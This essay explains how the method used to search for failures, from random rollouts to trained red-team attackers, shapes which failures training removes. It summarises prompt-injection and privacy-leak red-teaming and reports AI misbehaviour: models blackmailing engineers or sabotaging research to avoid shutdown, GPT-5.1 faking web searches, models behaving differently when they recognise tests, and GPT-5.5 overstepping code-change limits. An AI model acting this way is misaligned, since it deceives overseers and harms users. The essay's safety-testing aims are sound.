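# How the search method used to find failures determines which failures training removes

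## What does it mean to find a failure and train it away?

Developers of software and AI systems look for failures before their users run into them, then change the system so that it stops failing. A failure here is an input or an episode on which the system breaks its specification, the statement of what it should do. Nobody can try every input, so every developer relies on a search method, a procedure for choosing which inputs to test, such as sampling at random or having a person try to trick a chatbot. Different methods find different failures. Software testers have long faced the question of what happens to the failures a search missed once the developer has repaired the ones it found. The problem is harder now that developers repair AI models by training them.

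### The find-and-repair loop

The developer chooses inputs, runs the system on them, judges the outputs, and repairs the system where it failed, then repeats the process.

A shop might use a language model for its customer-service chat. The model can look up orders, and it occasionally tells one customer something about another, such as a home address. In the first step of finding and repairing this failure, a person or a program writes messages for the model, such as a question about a late parcel. In the second, the model looks up the order and replies. One complete run from a starting condition is called a rollout. In the third, a judge, which software testers call an oracle, decides whether the reply is a failure. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule that checks for addresses other than the customer's own, or a classifier, which is a second model that sorts outputs into acceptable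 and unacceptable. Judges make mistakes, and a leak that the judge misses never reaches the fourth step, the repair.

For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) at the software firm Salesforce built a mock company database and had nine language models use it to answer customers. Some test messages asked for other customers' email addresses, phone numbers or orders, and others asked for internal company information. Another language model counted the refusals. Under ordinary instructions, no model refused more than 3% of these requests.

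Huang and colleagues tried to fix the failure by adding a written instruction to decline. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from refusing none of the requests to refusing 34%, while its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 12.2% to 9.5%. In longer conversations, it refused only 27% with the same instruction. Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025), in *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, found the same weakness when they probed agents over several turns of conversation and exposed leaks that defences built for single messages did not stop.

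An instruction is only one kind of repair. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated the first three steps: one model wrote the tests, a second answered them and a classifier judged the answers. The failures they found included leaks of personal information from the training data. For the fourth step, they listed several options, including blocking certain phrases, removing the offending text from the next model's training data, putting an example of good behaviour in the prompt, and training the model to make the bad output less likely.

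### Patching and training

A developer can fix a flaw in a conventional program by editing its code. SQL injection, for example, exploits programs that paste a user's text straight into a database query. Queries are written in a language called SQL, so a user who types a piece of SQL can get the database to execute it. The developer can fix this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the user's text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, explains that the database engine can then never treat the text as a command, whatever the user types. The developer doesn't have to find every malicious input, because one is enough to reveal the cause and the edit removes it.

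Language models have a similar weakness, prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in an email or web page it is processing. There is no equivalent of a parameterised query to prevent this, because the model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. The Record, a cyber security news site, reported the agency's view that prompt injection will remain a risk that no product can fully remove.

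Even in ordinary programs, "the cause" of a failure is hard to define. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argued in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that a program has no unique set of faults. When software fails some tests, a programmer changes it until it passes, and people then call whatever the programmer changed "the fault". Another programmer could have made a different change, leaving a program that passes the same tests but behaves differently on other inputs.

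Training makes this much worse. A language model has no line of code for its rule about addresses. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training changes many of them at once until the model does better on a set of examples. The examples determine what the model should do only on those inputs. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suspect that this is why models can still leak company information, or do something worse, in scenarios unlike the ones in their training.

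Training may fix too little. The shop's model may stop giving out addresses when the question is about a parcel but still give them out when the question is about a refund. Training may also fix more than expected, so that the model stops revealing phone numbers and order histories even though no test covered them. Or it may cause a new failure, such as refusing to tell customers their own addresses.

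### Forms of training

Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to train a failure away. A person or a stronger model writes a correct reply to each failing message, and training makes the model more likely to produce that reply. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need written answers. The model produces its own replies, a judge scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For the shop, the judge would penalize a leak.

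The penalty has to be designed carefully. *It Takes Two* (2026), a study of privacy training from the Korean institute KAIST, tested a scoring rule from earlier work that takes the share of the needed facts that appear in the reply and subtracts the share of the forbidden facts that appear. A reply that discloses everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that discloses nothing also scores 0, so the model can score above 0 only by distinguishing needed facts from forbidden ones.

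Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen because it fails on them. The training can use either fine-tuning or RL. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, fine-tuned their target on refusals of the attacks they had collected. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, used RL to make OpenAI's GPT-5.6 resist prompt injection. The attacks came from a model they had trained for the purpose at about the scale of OpenAI's largest RL runs. They worked at that scale because models quickly overfit to small collections of attacks, learning to resist the particular patterns in the collection while staying vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

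*It Takes Two* reports how well such training works on private data. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 35% on withholding what it should withhold. RL raised this to 74% and supervised fine-tuning to 67%, but the score for including the facts the task needed fell from 68% to 61% under RL and to 64% under fine-tuning. On PrivacyLens, a separate benchmark in which the model acts through tools, leakage fell only from 47% to 40% with RL and to 45% with fine-tuning. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, another small model, both kinds of training improved withholding on tasks like the training ones, but leakage on PrivacyLens rose by two to four points. That rise could be noise, but it is no sign that the model learned a general rule. The study's own method, a more elaborate form of training, did better on Qwen (84% withholding, 36% leakage), though more than three quarters of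 the original leakage remained.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that RL on about 700 synthetic examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens and preserved the model's usefulness.

Training away a failure can make a model worse in other ways, so careful developers test for that too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train ten kinds of failure, including privacy violations, out of small models. They disqualified any training method that clearly lowered the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

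### Five ways to search

Someone has to find failures before they can be used for training. Five search methods cover most current practice, and they differ in what they require and how they pick the next test.

Random rollouts are the simplest search method. The tester draws inputs at random, ideally from the distribution of real use, and sees which ones cause failures. For example, the shop could replay a random sample of last month's conversations. This method requires a system the tester can run, a source of realistic inputs and a judge. Earlier results don't affect later draws.

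Fuzzing comes from software security. A fuzzer is a program that produces huge numbers of odd inputs, often by making small random changes to earlier ones. Many fuzzers keep an input for further changes if it made the system run code that no earlier input had reached. The system has to run fast, the fuzzer needs some measurement of what happened inside the system, and the judge is often as crude as a check for crashes.

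A formal verifier checks a whole set of inputs at once. It takes a mathematical description of the system and an equally exact specification, and tries to prove that no input in the set breaks the specification. To use one, the shop would first have to define "private" mathematically. If the proof fails, the verifier may return a counterexample, which is an input that makes the system fail.

A trained attacker is a red-team model that a developer has trained to make another language model, the target, fail. Some developers only prompt a red-team model instead of training it. In Yun and colleagues' set-up, the attacker writes a message, the target replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is harmful. RL uses this probability as the attacker's reward, so the attacker's next messages resemble those that have scored well. The attacker needs a great many queries to the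 target and an automatic judge, but not access to the target's weights.

Human testers need access to the system, a brief and a wage. They choose each test based on their experience and the last reply, and can judge the results as they go. Perez and colleagues considered paid testers effective but too expensive to find many failures or very varied ones. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 products at Microsoft and called the human element crucial in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. Wallace and colleagues' attacker found more working attacks than people did in the same scenarios, but they acknowledged that people may find whole classes of attack that it would miss.

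### Regions and rates

To compare search methods, Frankl and colleagues used terms a tester can define instead of the word "fault." A *failure region* is a set of failing inputs that one repair fixes together. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of inputs in real use, including how often customers ask about parcels or refunds, and in which languages. A region's *failure rate* is the probability that one input drawn from real use falls in it. Its *detection rate* is the probability that one test selected using a given search method falls in it.

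The two rates can differ widely. Suppose the shop's model leaks in two situations. It mixes up the orders of people who share a delivery address, which happens in one conversation in 2,000. It also leaks when a message contains pages of garbled characters, which customers send perhaps once in ten million conversations. A fuzzer might find the garbled-text leak within an hour and never produce a shared address. If the developer then repairs only what the fuzzer found, customers are hardly any safer. For this reason, Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods by delivered reliability, meaning how rarely the system fails in use after the developer has repaired every failure found, and derived formulas for it.

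Their model assumes that all testers who see a given failure will make the same repair. They thought this was unrealistic, because how a tester found a failing input can affect the tester's guess about what is wrong. In training, the repair depends directly on the failing inputs, because they are the training data. The search method therefore determines which regions the tests hit and also helps determine how large a region each repair removes.

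### Two extreme answers

How much the second effect matters is an open question. At one extreme, training removes only the failures that the search found. The model learns to handle those messages and close copies of them, but failures in every region the search missed remain, so the choice of search method almost entirely determines which failures training removes. At the other extreme, the model learns a general rule from the found failures, such as never telling one customer about another, and learning the rule also removes failures that nobody found. We call this carry-over. If carry-over were complete, the choice of search method would hardly matter, because training on any handful of failures would remove the rest.

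Anthropic has tried to remove the same failure with training data very close to the test and with data far from it. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to misbehave in very similar scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on near-copies of the test brought no improvement on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. The researchers then trained on ordinary conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This matched the best gains on the original test with one twenty-eighth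 of the text, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

A good score on the original test isn't enough to show which of the two answers is right. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of that test. The other, Sonnet 4.5, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Kutasov and colleagues do think a narrow fix is sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's refusals).

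Most results fall between the extremes. Wallace and colleagues kept whole scenarios and classes of successful attack out of GPT-5.6's training, and by the end the model resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these unseen groups, and 89% in the best case. Training against varied targets seems to help. When Chen and colleagues' agents trained against a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise, but with three to five benchmarks from different sources, models trained with the top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, for all ten kinds of failure.

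## Why does the choice of search method affect what remains?

Software engineers worked out much of the answer for ordinary programs, where a repair removes one failure region and leaves the others unchanged. They started in the 1980s with a narrower question, whether a tester who thinks about where to look finds more failures than one who picks inputs at random.

### Random testing against partition testing

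In partition testing, the more deliberate method, the tester divides all possible inputs into classes that the program should treat alike, then tries at least one input from each. The shop's tester might have one class for parcels and another for refunds. If the program failed on either all or none of the inputs in each class, one test per class would find every failure.

In 1984 Duran and Ntafos simulated programs whose inputs were divided into 25 or 50 classes. Each class had a 2% chance of failing on nearly all its inputs, and otherwise failed on fewer than 4.9% of them. One test per class did little better than the same number of random tests, even though the set-up seemed to favour partition testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this so counterintuitive that they varied the simulation to see if the result would hold. In every variation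 on the original set-up, random testing was at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure. In one of Duran and Ntafos's cases, 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests, and the random tests may well take less work because nobody has to devise the classes.

Making the classes more uniform hardly helped either. Partition testing gained a real advantage only when the classes singled out parts of the program that were likely to fail, so that those parts got more tests than they would by chance. Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code such as routines that the project's least experienced programmer wrote or that somebody feels uneasy about.

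Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, replaced the simulations with algebra. A small example shows the effect they studied. Suppose a program has 100 possible inputs, 9 of which fail, and the tester can run two tests. Two random tests find a failure with probability 1 − 0.91², or 17%. Suppose the tester instead divides the inputs into a class of 90 and a class of 10, and tests one random input from each. If all the failing inputs are in the small class, the chance of finding one is 90%. If they are all in the large class, the chance is 10%, which is worse than testing at random.

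Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, summarised the conditions under which partition testing is never worse than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng had proved this for classes of equal size that get the same number of tests. Chen and Yu extended the proof to classes of any size, as long as each gets tests in proportion to its size. To do better than this, a tester has to know something about which classes fail more often.

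All these studies scored a method by its chance of finding at least one failure. That is a poor score for a developer who wants a reliable program, because some failures happen far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the bugs each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such bugs prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one bug that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

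### Deriving what remains

Frankl and colleagues instead asked how often the program still fails after the repairs. They compared operational testing, in which the tester draws inputs from the operational profile and waits for failures, with targeted testing (they called it debug testing), in which the tester looks wherever they expect failures.

Start with a program that has one failure region, with failure rate q. The search method has detection rate d for that region, so a single test misses it with probability 1 − d. If the tests are independent of each other, T tests all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵀ. In that case nobody repairs the region and the program keeps failing at rate q. If any test hits the region, the developer repairs it and the rate drops to 0. Averaged over many repetitions of the same test campaign, the failure probability that remains is

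q × (1 − d)ᵀ + 0 × [1 − (1 − d)ᵀ] = q(1 − d)ᵀ

Most programs have several regions. If these don't overlap, the program's failure probability is the sum of the failure rates of the regions still in it. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so for m regions the expected failure probability is

q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ + … + qₘ(1 − dₘ)ᵀ

Operational testing is the special case where each d equals its q, because the tests hit each region as often as users do. Each term is then q(1 − q)ᵀ.

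A term in this sum is large when users often run into the region and the search rarely does. With only one region and the same number of tests for both methods, targeted testing leaves a more reliable program whenever d is greater than q. If a targeted test costs a hundred times as much as replaying a customer's conversation, and the rates are small, it must be more than a hundred times as likely to hit the region for targeted testing to leave a more reliable program on the same budget.

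With many regions, targeted testing is certain to do at least as well if its detection rate is at least as high as the failure rate in every region. Frankl and colleagues thought that testers who trust their intuition usually assume this condition holds, and they called that a very strong assumption.

### A worked example

Frankl and colleagues imagined a program with 20 failure regions. One has a failure rate of 0.001 and the other 19 have a rate of 0.0001 each, so the program fails on 0.29% of inputs. The targeted tester divides the inputs into 20 subdomains, each containing one region, and runs 20 of the 400 tests in each. A test in the first subdomain hits the big region with probability 0.05. A test in any other subdomain hits its small region with probability only 0.00001.

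After the repairs, the big region contributes 0.001 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.00036. The exponent is 20 rather than 400 because only 20 of the tests go to its subdomain. The small regions contribute 19 × 0.0001 × 0.99999²⁰, which is still about 0.0019. The total is 0.00226.

After 400 operational tests, the big region contributes 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or 0.00067, to the expected failure rate, and the small ones together contribute 19 × 0.0001 × 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or 0.00183. The total, 0.00250, is higher than after targeted testing, so targeted testing delivers the better program. But operational testing was more likely to find at least one failure (69% to 64%), so the older measure would have led to choosing the wrong method.

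Further testing reverses the result:

| Number of tests | Failure probability left by targeted testing | Failure probability left by operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 400 | 0.00226 | 0.00250 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0007 |

The targeted tester soon removes the big region and then has almost no chance of finding anything else. Operational testing keeps finding the small regions, and after 10,000 tests only about seven remain on average. Frankl and colleagues admitted that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to give targeted testing its early lead, and that the lead is small. More generally, the better method depends on how many tests the developer can run and which regions earlier repairs have already removed.

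Targeted testing can also start behind operational testing and overtake it later. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, considered a population of programs instead of a single one. Each program could contain up to 10 large failure regions, each present with probability 10%, and up to 20 small ones, each present with probability 90%. The targeted tester was equally good at finding every region. Operational testing was ahead at first because it quickly found the large regions, but targeted testing caught up after 16,384 tests and then took the lead.

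When the averages were equal, about one in ten of the programs given targeted testing still contained a large failure region, compared with almost none of the others. A developer who will release only one program may care more about this difference than about the average.

### The debugger's nightmare

Frankl and colleagues used the term "debugger's nightmare" for a situation in which a tester keeps finding and removing failures but the program hardly gets more reliable. This happens when the search has high detection rates for regions that users almost never reach and a low detection rate for a region they reach often.

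Suppose that, besides the shared-address leak, which affects one conversation in 2,000, the shop has 100 separate garbled-text leaks, each of which affects one conversation in ten million. Each fuzzer test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering any given garbled-text leak, but only a one-in-a-million chance of triggering the shared-address leak. After 5,000 tests, the fuzzer has found about 99 of the garbled-text leaks, and repairing them lowers the failure probability from 0.00051 to 0.00050. Replaying 5,000 ordinary conversations would typically find only the shared-address leak, and repairing what it found would lower the failure probability to about 0.00005 on average.

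A tester's intuition about where failures are can be quite good and still mislead. In another of Frankl and colleagues' examples, a program has one region with a failure rate of 0.01 and five with a rate of 0.001 each. The tester knows roughly where the small regions are and runs one test in each of six subdomains. Each test aimed at a small region has a 50% chance of hitting it, and the test aimed at the big region has a 1% chance. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, against 9% for six operational tests. However, the targeted tester is less likely to reduce the program's failure probability from 0.015 to 0.01 or lower, succeeding 4.1% of the time against 5.8% for the operational tester. Reaching that target requires removing either the big region or all five small ones, and the operational tester has six chances to hit the big region instead of one.

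### How to divide the effort

Frankl and colleagues also worked out how a tester should spread a fixed amount of detection effort, meaning a fixed sum of detection rates, over the regions. Shifting a little of it from region 1 to region 2 makes region 1 more likely to survive and region 2 less likely. Differentiating the formula gives the point at which further shifting stops helping, which is where

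q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ⁻¹ = q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ⁻¹

The best plan never gives a region a higher detection rate than one that fails more often in use, but how far apart the rates should be depends on the number of tests. Say one region has a failure rate of 0.001 in use, another has 0.0001, and their detection rates must add up to 0.02. Up to about 115 tests, the best plan gives the frequent region the full 0.02. With 500 tests, the best detection rates are about 0.0123 and 0.0077, which are much closer to equal because more effort on the frequent region would mostly find it again. As the number of tests grows without limit, the best plan approaches equal rates.

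Testers don't know the regions in advance, so they can't apply the equation directly. But it still gives them a reason to start with the situations users meet most often and widen the search as the budget grows.

### The assumptions, and what training does to them

Frankl and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple. Several of its assumptions were already doubtful for ordinary programs, and they are even more doubtful for training.

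A detection rate that assumes the judge notices every failure is too high if the judge misses some. If the judge recognises only half the failures in a region, the effective detection rate there is halved. If the shop's judge checks replies only for street addresses, it misses a reply telling a caller that Mrs Jones lives in the blue house opposite the station. The effective detection rate for that kind of leak is then zero, whichever search method the shop uses. Zhao notes that language models acting as judges can favour long answers and answers like their own, and that agreement among several judges can't reveal a bias they all share. A bad judge does more harm in reinforcement learning, because its score also determines the repair, and the model may learn to leak in the way that the judge misses.

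The formula also requires perfect repairs, which remove the whole region and add no new failures. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), adversarial training lowered image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary test images from 88% to 76% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but caused no loss on handwritten digits. Such a drop means the repair has added failures on inputs that users actually send, which the formula does not count. Repairs can also be too small. Frankl and colleagues mentioned a programmer who fixes only the part of a region that lies in the subdomain under test.

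The formula requires regions to be separate and the same for every tester, but what a training run removes can depend on the other examples in the training data and on how long the training lasts. Zhao cites experiments by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only a prompt's format, not its meaning, moved the accuracy of the model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points, so two wordings of the same question could fall on different sides of a region's border. A language model may also answer the same message differently each time, whereas Frankl and colleagues' program always gives the same output for the same input.

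Finally, they measured a region's importance only by its frequency, so a leaked home address counts the same as a clumsy sentence. As a partial remedy, they suggested applying the formula separately to failures at each level of severity. For a customer-service model, Zhao similarly proposes a release criterion that counts only serious failures, such as disclosing private account information.

Frequency is hard to determine for a general-purpose model because users ask it different things. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses benchmark datasets as stand-ins for the operational profile, the unknown mix of inputs a model receives in use. Zhao reports that in this evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sent nine of the easier questions for every harder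 one would see it succeed 87% of the time, while a user with the reverse mix would see it succeed 59% of the time.

Attackers are a worse problem, because they choose their inputs. The shop's garbled-text leaks are harmless when they happen by accident in one in ten million conversations, but once somebody posts one on a forum, other people can trigger it deliberately. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) applied the argument about delivered reliability to neural networks. They planned to look for failures where real inputs are common and retrain the network on those, to avoid wasting tests on rare inputs. But they restricted the plan to naturally occurring errors, because an attacker's behavior is hard to describe with a probability distribution. For security failures, then, a low q measured on past conversations is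 weak grounds for ignoring a region.

### Adding carry-over

So far, each repair has removed one region. But Frankl and colleagues pointed out that if one change fixes one set of failures and a second change fixes another, some third change would always fix both. A real programmer might not think of that third change. Carry-over in training amounts to making it after seeing only one of the two sets.

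If one repair removes two regions together, the formula can treat them as a single region whose failure rate is the sum of their failure rates and whose detection rate is the sum of their detection rates.

In an invented example, a developer runs 500 tests with a trained attacker. Region A has a failure rate of 0.0001, and the attacker hits it with probability 0.01 per test. Region B has a failure rate of 0.001, but the attacker never hits it.

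Without carry-over, the remaining failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ + 0.001 × 1⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0010, because the attacker almost certainly finds A but leaves B unchanged. With full carry-over, the two regions become one, and the remaining probability is 0.0011 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.000007. The program then fails about 140 times less often, even though the attacker and the tests are the same.

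Carry-over also changes which method is better. Without carry-over, sampling 500 inputs from real use would leave a failure probability of about 0.0007, compared with 0.0010 for the attacker. With full carry-over, sampling would leave about 0.0006, nearly 90 times as much as the attacker. If repairing either region also removes a fixed share of the other, the attacker does better once that share exceeds roughly one third, even though it cannot find B at all.

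If training carried over completely between all regions, finding a single failure would be enough to repair everything. The expected failure probability after training would be the program's original failure probability multiplied by the chance that the search found nothing. Duran and Ntafos's score, the chance of finding at least one failure, would then be the right one. The debugger's nightmare could not happen, because training on garbled text would also protect people who share an address. How much the choice of search method matters therefore depends on how far training carries over from one region to another, which only experiments on trained models can measure.

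## What do random rollouts find and miss?

Training can generalize only from failures that someone has found. Random rollouts mostly find common failures, because they hit each failure region at the same rate as users do. In 10,000 rollouts, the shop's shared-address leak would turn up about five times, but a leak that affects one conversation in ten million almost certainly wouldn't turn up.

The main advantage of random rollouts is that their results describe what users will experience. Ten failures in 10,000 rollouts give an estimated failure rate of 0.1%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true rate over many repetitions. It includes kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, as long as the judge recognises them.

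Musa and Ackerman explained in *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989) that if testers choose cases strictly at random from the operational profile, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate customers see later. Testers who leave out repetitive cases improve the program faster, but then have to adjust the measured rate. In the article's example, the expected rate in use is half the rate in testing.

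### What a clean result proves

Suppose the shop replays 3,000 conversations and sees no leak. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − q)ᴺ. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − q)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

After 3,000 conversations without a leak, the shop can say with 95% confidence that its model leaks in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But a test of this size has a 22% chance of missing the shared-address leak, which occurs in one conversation in 2,000.

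Halving the bound takes twice as many clean runs, which soon becomes impractical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for whom one crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To justify selling the car, the company must show that the car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, which takes about 300 million miles without a crash by the 3/N rule.

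The bound also applies only to the system that produced the clean runs. If the shop finds a leak in conversation 2,900 and retrains the model, the 2,899 clean runs before it are weak evidence about the new version, because training may have changed the model's behaviour anywhere.

### The same bias in reinforcement learning

Ordinary RL usually draws its training episodes at random too. A failure that occurs at rate q will appear about qN times in N episodes, and the judge can penalise it each time. If the shop trains its model on 20,000 conversations, the shared-address leak will occur about ten times. The leak that affects one conversation in ten million has only a one-in-500 chance of occurring at all.

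The model gets no direct learning signal from a region it never encounters. Its behaviour there may still improve or worsen through carry-over, but training includes no test of which. The signal also weakens as training succeeds. An agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes produces about 100 failures in 100,000 episodes, but only about one after training cuts its failure rate to one in 100,000.

### Rare falls and crashes

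Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much random testing misses in two simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing from a random starting pose, and failed if it fell. In the other, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated track, and failed if it hit a wall. They tested five agents for each task.

After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no fall. Even with 300,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no fall would be about 7%.

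The researchers instead trained a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. Running the predictor takes much less computation than running the agent. For the humanoid, the tester draws 10,000 poses at random, scores them all with the predictor, and runs the agent only from the pose with the highest score. If the agent stays up, the tester draws another 10,000. Every pose still comes from the ordinary distribution, so the falls found this way could happen in normal use.

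| Task (median agent) | Episodes to find a failure, random | Episodes, with predictor | Time, random | Time, with predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |

The search needed a median of 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for driving. Training the predictor took 70 minutes for the humanoid and 5 minutes for driving. Including that time, the search was still 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving.

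Random testing was also a poor way to choose between models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at even intervals during training. By the end of the random tests, 36 had never failed, so a tester had no basis for ranking those 36. Testing with the predictor soon revealed the weak versions, and the version chosen this way was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

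The tester also couldn't just choose the last version, because reliability did not rise steadily over training. The researchers attributed this to the frequency bias in RL, because the agent met so few failures that training did little to make them rarer.

### How the predictor learns from weaker agents

The finished agent rarely fails, so its episodes contain few examples from which a predictor can learn to recognize failure. Uesato and colleagues therefore used episodes from earlier in training, when the agent failed more often. For the humanoid, some of these episodes included random noise that the training procedure had added to the agent's actions. They also gave the predictor the stage of training and the amount of noise, so it could learn how failures changed with both.

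To see why this can work, suppose that the chance of a fall is the difficulty of the starting pose multiplied by the weakness of the agent. An early agent that falls 100 times as often then supplies 100 times as many examples of difficult poses. The predictor's estimate of the finished agent's weakness may be far off, but the tester only needs to know which poses are hardest, and under this assumption the ranking of poses is the same for both agents.

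The assumption fails if the finished agent falls from poses that the early agents handled well. Those poses would get low scores, so the tester would hardly ever try them, even if the finished agent fell from them every time. Random sampling would still try them at their normal rate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged that their approach is insufficient in such cases.

They had some evidence that this had not happened in their two tasks. The tester can also use the predictor to estimate the overall failure rate, by trying difficult starts more often than they occur in use and giving each failure from them proportionally less weight. If the tester tries a kind of pose 100 times as often as it occurs in use, each failure from it counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as every start that can lead to a failure has some chance of being selected.

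For the humanoid, getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time took 15,000 guided episodes, compared with 510,000 random ones. For driving, it took 750 guided episodes, compared with 11,000 random ones. If the predictor had rated a large group of failing starts as very unlikely to fail, the guided estimates would have varied wildly. To guard against this, a tester can run random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

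### Rerunning old failures

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, restarting the finished humanoid agent from poses that had led to falls during training. This typically found a fall within about 10,000 episodes, far fewer than random testing needed. But one of the five agents no longer fell from any of these poses, and the researchers had to go back to random testing to find one it still fell from. They noted that an agent can learn to handle the starting poses it trained on and still fail from others. A developer who checks a repair by rerunning the failures that prompted it can miss remaining failures for the same reason.

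Uesato and colleagues trained the driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which made crashes on the ordinary tracks about 20 times rarer. The agents met difficult situations often during training, instead of only when they came up by chance.

### Replaying real conversations

For a chatbot, the nearest thing to the operational profile is the record of what people have typed into it. In December 2025, OpenAI described tests that use this record and called them production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed the idea further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations with an older ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. A grader model checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure, such as misreporting what a tool had returned. A separate automated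 audit looked for other kinds.

OpenAI studied about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. It knew of one significant new kind of misbehaviour from this period, which it called calculator hacking: GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The audit would have found this before GPT-5.1's release, but OpenAI ran it only afterwards. Catching one fairly common failure is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

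Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These conversations are older than GPT-5.1, but the model hacked the calculator about as often in the replays as it had in real use, so the failure did not depend on recent conversations.

OpenAI also tests models on hard prompts, taken from real conversations where earlier models gave bad answers. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 produced any extremist content in these tests, but in real use the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between the two models. The replay predicted a smaller rise. Across three releases and nine kinds of disallowed content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. Hard prompts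 have the same weakness as the humanoid's old poses, since they mainly show whether a new model still fails where its predecessors did.

Replays are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than constructed tests are. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, but at least 98.9% of records from each group of constructed tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass the constructed tests and still misbehave in real use.

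### Replaying the work of agents

Replays are harder when the model can act. A coding agent may make hundreds of changes to files and other systems in one task, and letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore gives another language model access to the original task and a copy of the code, and has it imitate the responses of the agent's tools.

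OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a replay of coding tasks by the company's staff. In the replay, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what code it could change, and start work when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behavior was minor. For both models, 0.01% of cases reached the second-highest severity level and none reached the highest.

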